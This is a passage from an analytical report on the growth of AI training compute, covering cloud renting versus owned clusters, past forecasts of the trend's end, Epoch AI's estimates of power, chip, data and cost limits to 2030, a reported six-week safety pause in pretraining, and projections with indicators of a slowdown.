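Amazon's Trainium depends more on the cloud business. Its designers came from Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015 for a reported $370 million, and Anthropic now helps develop new generations of the chip. In at least one of the partnerships the FTC studied, a participant estimated that working together on chips had improved the chips' performance for the price. The public version of the FTC's report omits the participant's name and the size of the gain.

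### What the owners managed by themselves

Companies with their own machines kept up with the renters in total capacity. One way to test how much renting mattered is to leave the rented runs out of the list of compute records. The long-run growth rate hardly changes:

| From | To | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4 (March 2023), rented | 5.4-fold |
| AlexNet (2012) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023), owned | 5.2-fold |
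| PaLM (April 2022), owned | Grok 4 (July 2025), owned | 5.1-fold |

The dates change more. Without GPT-4, the largest run would have passed 2 × 10^25 FLOP nine months later, with Gemini Ultra. Without GPT-3, training runs would have reached its level of compute up to 19 months later, when DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021. In both cases, a company with its own machines caught up in less than two years.

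The test assumes that Google, Meta and xAI would have acted as they did even if OpenAI had never trained its models, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, Google's leaders saw ChatGPT and similar products as an existential threat to its search business in 2023. Without those products, Google might have trained Gemini Ultra later. If renting sped up Google's projects by strengthening its competitors, it contributed more to the growth of training runs than the table shows.

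Demand from the laboratories also helped the cloud grow. ChatGPT set off a surge in investment, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By April 2026 the largest cloud and internet companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not meet demand. Many of the machines exist because laboratories wanted to train larger models, so the growth of the cloud was not an independent cause of the growth in training runs.

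Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute. The large supply built for other customers helped OpenAI expand faster in 2025 than the world's total capacity did. A laboratory that had to build all its own computing capacity would have found it harder to grow faster than the industry, especially since gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

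The evidence is fairly strong that cloud companies affected who could compete and how soon. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have reached the frontier much later, if at all. The evidence that they had a large effect on the overall growth rate is weaker, because that effect depends on how much Google, Meta and xAI would have slowed down with fewer competitors.

### What would measure the effect?

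A better estimate would need details that developers rarely publish about each large training run: how many chip-hours it took, who owned the chips, what the developer paid and how long it had committed to pay. Knowing how much of the time each dedicated cluster was in use would also help. Researchers could then work out which developers could have afforded to own their machines and how much renting saved them.

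To estimate how much later training runs would have happened without rented computing, researchers would also need to know what other offers the laboratories had. Records from 2019 to 2023, such as loan offers, rejected bids and internal plans, would be especially useful, because the finance available in 2026 came after years of rapid revenue growth. The FTC collected some of the partnership documents but had to combine or remove confidential details before publication.

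The chip shortage of 2023 might serve as a natural experiment. If cloud companies supplied their partners first and made similar laboratories wait, the difference in progress between the two groups would show how much access to rented chips mattered. Researchers would need records of the waiting times and of the runs that developers postponed or abandoned. Epoch AI's database cannot provide these because it includes only models that were trained.

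## How far can the trend be extrapolated?

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in July 2030. Whether anyone could carry out such a run depends on how much time, power, hardware, data and money it would take. Analysts have been comparing those needs with the likely supply since 2018.

### Two forecasts that the trend would end

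Less than two months after OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford that growth. Carey assumed that compute would keep growing about tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost around $10 million, including earlier experiments. A company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon's or Google's annual research and development spending at the time. The US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project.

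On those assumptions, companies would drop out after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after five or six. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper could stretch this to about ten years. (A slip in Carey's formula makes the cost grow slightly too slowly, so the estimates without such chips are 7–9% too long.)

The trend ended, but not for lack of money. By April 2022, near the start of Carey's range, a training run on the trend would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Google's PaLM, released that month, used 2.5 × 10^24, about 450 times less. A year later, GPT-4 used up roughly $40 million of hardware and energy, one five-hundredth of Carey's limit for a company. Carey had called the figures upper bounds and acknowledged that growth might stop sooner. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was further off when he told a congressional hearing in 2018 that the company expected the trend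 to continue for another five years.

Lohn and Musser made a similar argument in 2022. They calculated that, at Google's cloud prices, a model on the 3.4-month trend would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022. By October 2024 it would cost about $450 billion, as large a share of GDP as the Apollo programme had taken in a year, and by June 2026 it would cost more than US annual GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and had possibly broken already.

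GPT-3 fell well below the trend line, using about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute instead of the 20,000 projected by the trend. Lohn and Musser got much closer for GPT-4 by using OpenAI's scaling laws instead of the trend line. They guessed that GPT-4 would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate, although Lohn and Musser's cost estimate of $200 million was too high.

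The growth rate accounts for more than five years of the error in their GDP calculation. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute per dollar doubles every four years, and GPT-3 cost $1.65 million, as they calculated, the cost of the largest run rises 4.2-fold a year and passes US GDP in early 2032. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, the date was November 2026. Their argument still works with the later date.

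The forecasters' budget forecasts have held up better, at least for single training runs. Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and if costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a run will reach Carey's limit of $20 billion in mid-2028. That limit was roughly equal to one company's yearly research budget in 2017, whereas OpenAI alone planned to spend a total of $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about making chips work together. They wrote that traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and their largest example was a cluster of 4,480 GPUs. xAI used more than 20 times as many for Grok 3.

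### What would a run in 2030 need?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined each physical limit separately. It assumed training runs of two to nine months and a developer that could use 10–40% of the available power or chips.

| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
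| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the cluster | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last row concerns steps that must happen in sequence. Each batch must pass through every layer in order, and the next batch cannot start until the chips have adjusted the weights. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to the critical batch size.

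Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. It did not ask whether companies would want to pay for such a run.

### How long can a run last?

Training runs for frontier models have grown about 1.4 to 1.5 times longer each year, and they cannot keep growing at that rate for much longer. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.5's training run was about four months. If run length kept growing at the same rate from there, it would reach a year between late 2027 and mid-2028.

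A year is a practical ceiling, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can't change its hardware or methods during the run. If both together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of T years yields compute, adjusted for better methods, in proportion to:

T × e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r

Clusters for the largest runs have become about 2.4 times as powerful each year, which adds ln 2.4, or 0.88, to r. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, they add 0.52. The best length for a run is then 1 / 1.40 years, or about nine months. For a developer with a fixed budget, whose hardware improves only as fast as chips' performance per dollar, it is about 13 months. These figures are rough because real developers can add chips or change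 methods partway through, but they support Epoch AI's view that runs are unlikely to exceed a year.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only through larger and faster clusters. If clusters kept improving at the rate now needed for fivefold annual growth, training compute would grow 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold a year.

### Power and construction

Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, counting 1,700 watts for each of its roughly 16,000 chips and their share of the cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

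27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

This is a small fraction of the 1,200 gigawatts that all US power stations can produce, but a lot for one place. The nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. Only 27 US power stations exceeded 2.5 gigawatts, and most of their output was probably already under contract. The newest very large stations had taken about five years to build. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

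Developers can build their own gas or solar plants. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips it served, so power is more likely to delay a large training run than to make it unaffordable.

Delays may matter more as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait for more compute at each level of investment:

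| Investment | What the developer has to do | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | pay for a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

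Investors will probably pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next, rather than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. If each step takes longer than the last, growth slows even when every step succeeds. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

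The direction of the effect is more convincing than its estimated size. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, so a trillion dollars is fewer than two tenfold steps away. A one-year delay per step adds up to about two years, and the forecast of a five-year delay depends on the delays accumulating. Elsewhere, the same article estimates the delay at eight months per step and says it could be four months. OpenAI has not slowed down so far. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, and the company planned to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

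According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 1.5 million at Colossus 2.

### Can several sites share one run?

Training across several sites lets a developer draw on more than one local grid. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of all US data centres would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, leaving roughly 30 for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, giving the run 8 gigawatts, compared with 2–5 at a single campus. A national power shortage would still limit a run spread across many sites.

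The main cost is communication. With data parallelism, each site has to receive about two numbers per parameter after every batch. For Llama 3.1, at four bytes per number:

405 × 10^9 × 2 × 4 × 8 ≈ 2.6 × 10^13 bits per batch

Meta's cluster took about six seconds to process a batch. Moving the data within that time, so that the chips are never idle, would require a connection of about 4.3 terabits per second to each site. Over an ordinary fast internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take more than seven hours.

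Sites could exchange results less often. If they did so once every 500 batches, a connection of about 9 gigabits per second would be enough for Llama 3.1. But the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so the run might need more data or produce a worse model. Training over the internet is therefore plausible for small models but unattractive for the largest, whose developers can afford private fibre.

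Distance also rules out tensor parallelism between sites. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which hardly matters when sites exchange data once every six seconds. With tensor parallelism, a model with Llama 3.1's layers would need 504 exchanges for every small portion of data, and at that distance the signals' travel time alone would total 2.5 seconds.

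For 2030-scale training runs, Epoch AI considered connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second, roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times the Llama figure. It found these were in line with the growth of existing data-centre links and would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Bandwidth should therefore be easier to obtain than power.

### Chips, memory and data

In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's central estimate was that manufacturers could expand production enough by 2030 to supply one developer with 100 million H100-equivalents for training, which would provide 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

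Sales since then make that look attainable. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. According to Epoch AI's latest figure, from November 2026, the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If that growth lasted, the world total would pass 800 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and one developer would need about an eighth of it for training. OpenAI already had a similar share at the end of 2025, though that share covered all its work, not just training.

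Epoch AI sees some signs that the pace has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin. There was no such lull in Google's chips, known as TPUs. Epoch AI reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

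Data could also run short. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens, 52 times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. The indexed web has about 500 trillion words of unique text, much of it poor quality. Epoch AI expected this stock to grow by half by 2030, and thought that images, audio and video might triple the usable total. Developers can also repeat data or use models to generate more.

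Reinforcement learning uses compute to produce the material that the model learns from, so human writing may matter less than a supply of problems whose answers a computer can check. This probably makes data a weaker limit than it seemed in 2024, though nobody has shown publicly that the method works at 1,000 times today's scale.

### How much money would it take?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the cluster for the largest model of 2030 will cost about $200 billion. Carey had thought that only a government could spend that much on an experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Carey's is for a single experiment, while a company would use its cluster for many runs, and Epoch AI puts the cost of developing one model in the billions. Even so, Carey did not expect private companies to own machines on that scale.

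Whether they can keep expanding depends on total spending. Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, 2.5-fold growth in newly sold computing power requires spending to rise by:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7-fold a year

At this rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to about $4.7 trillion in 2030, more than 4% of today's world output. Investors might pay that if AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy. Epoch AI argues that leading developers' revenue, which had been tripling every year, could justify the investment.

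The companies that build data centres are already near the limit of what they can pay from their own earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, so growth depends more on investors' confidence.

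### When two developers use most of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimated that they used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. As an illustration, suppose the share is 20%, the two developers quadruple their compute every year and the world total triples:

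share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% in five, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80%.

The assumption that the world total triples each year now looks optimistic. The installed total grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, and if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth will settle at that rate. The two developers' share would then double in 1.5 years and reach 100% after 3.4 years, around the autumn of 2029 if their 20% share is for May 2026. They would slow down before then, because other companies also want chips and would bid up the price.

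Once the two developers have little share left to gain, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry's spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Without that acceleration, it still does not expect progress to stop. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could still improve their methods.

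A single run has more room to grow than a developer's total compute. In 2025, the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while they were under way, according to Epoch AI. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, run length stopped increasing, and world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, this share would double every year and reach 20% after three years. A developer could keep this up for a while by moving chips to the final run that are now used for experiments or for serving customers, but it would lose research and revenue.

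### Slowing down on purpose

Safety work can also delay training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute growth, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

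Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The essay proposes legislation that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model and let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk.

The delay is small compared with the trend. At fivefold a year, training compute grows by about 20% in six weeks, far less than the uncertainty in most estimates of a single model's compute. If Anthropic's next run was due a year after its last and was to be five times as large, a six-week delay would lower the growth between them from fivefold to 4.2-fold a year. The reduction might be smaller, since more chips will be available in January.

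The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects even less effect on what AI can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company loses little of the progress it would have made.

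Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions by Lifland's group about how AI would accelerate research. The group favours a much stronger slowdown, including limits on research compute.

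Delays would affect the long-term trend if companies repeated them or governments required them. A rule that added six weeks to every yearly model generation would slow growth from fivefold to roughly 4.2-fold a year. Competitors that did not follow the rule could still set training compute records.

### Projections to 2030

The table starts from Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and applies different growth rates for five years. The power column scales Epoch AI's figure of about 6 gigawatts for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

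| Assumption | Largest run in July 2030, in FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth throughout | 1.6 × 10^30 | 47 gigawatts |
| Fivefold until January 2028, then 3.5-fold as runs stop getting longer | 6 × 10^29 | 19 gigawatts |
| Fourfold growth throughout | 5 × 10^29 | 15 gigawatts |
| Fivefold until January 2028, then 2.5-fold, the rate for new chips | 3 × 10^29 | 8 gigawatts |
| 2.5-fold growth throughout | 5 × 10^28 | 1.5 gigawatts |

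Epoch AI's two published projections fall within this range. The 2024 study estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030. *AI in 2030* extends current trends to 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, or about 5 × 10^29 FLOP if Grok 4 is the baseline. According to Epoch AI, the trends could break if investor sentiment or regulation changes, if chips or power run short, or if AI automates much of its own development. Such automation could speed growth up.

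Fivefold growth throughout looks unlikely. It would require slightly more power than the upper end of Epoch AI's range for training across several sites, and training runs would have to keep getting longer even after they reached a year. The fourth row fits the expected supply best because it requires about 8 gigawatts, the amount Epoch AI thought the largest company could obtain.

Growth of only 2.5-fold a year is also possible. Some outsiders guess that the largest models of spring 2026 took about 10^27 FLOP. If so, record compute had doubled in the nine months since Grok 4, which is equivalent to that rate. This is weak evidence because it rests on a guess and covers only nine months, and the next large run could put growth back on the earlier trend.

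### What would show a slowdown early?

The largest training run as of the end of 2027 will be a fair test of the trend. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would bring it to 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP, and anything below 10^28 would mean growth of less than 3.3-fold a year. But developers may not publish enough to estimate the run's compute. Data centres are easier to observe, and a slowdown should appear there first, since a developer has to build a cluster before training on it.

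| What to watch | Latest value | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | growing 2.5-fold a year | growth below twofold after Rubin ships in volume |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | well under 6 million in January 2028 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of world compute | 15–20% at the end of 2025 | above 40%, with world supply growing no faster |
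| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | growing about 70% a year | growth below 30% |

The second of these signs may already be visible. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. If no larger site opens first, the record for a single site will have grown 2.5-fold in about 14 months, doubling every 11 months instead of every seven. A developer could still train a larger model by connecting several sites, so slower growth in the single-site record would be an early warning of slower growth in training compute, not proof of it.
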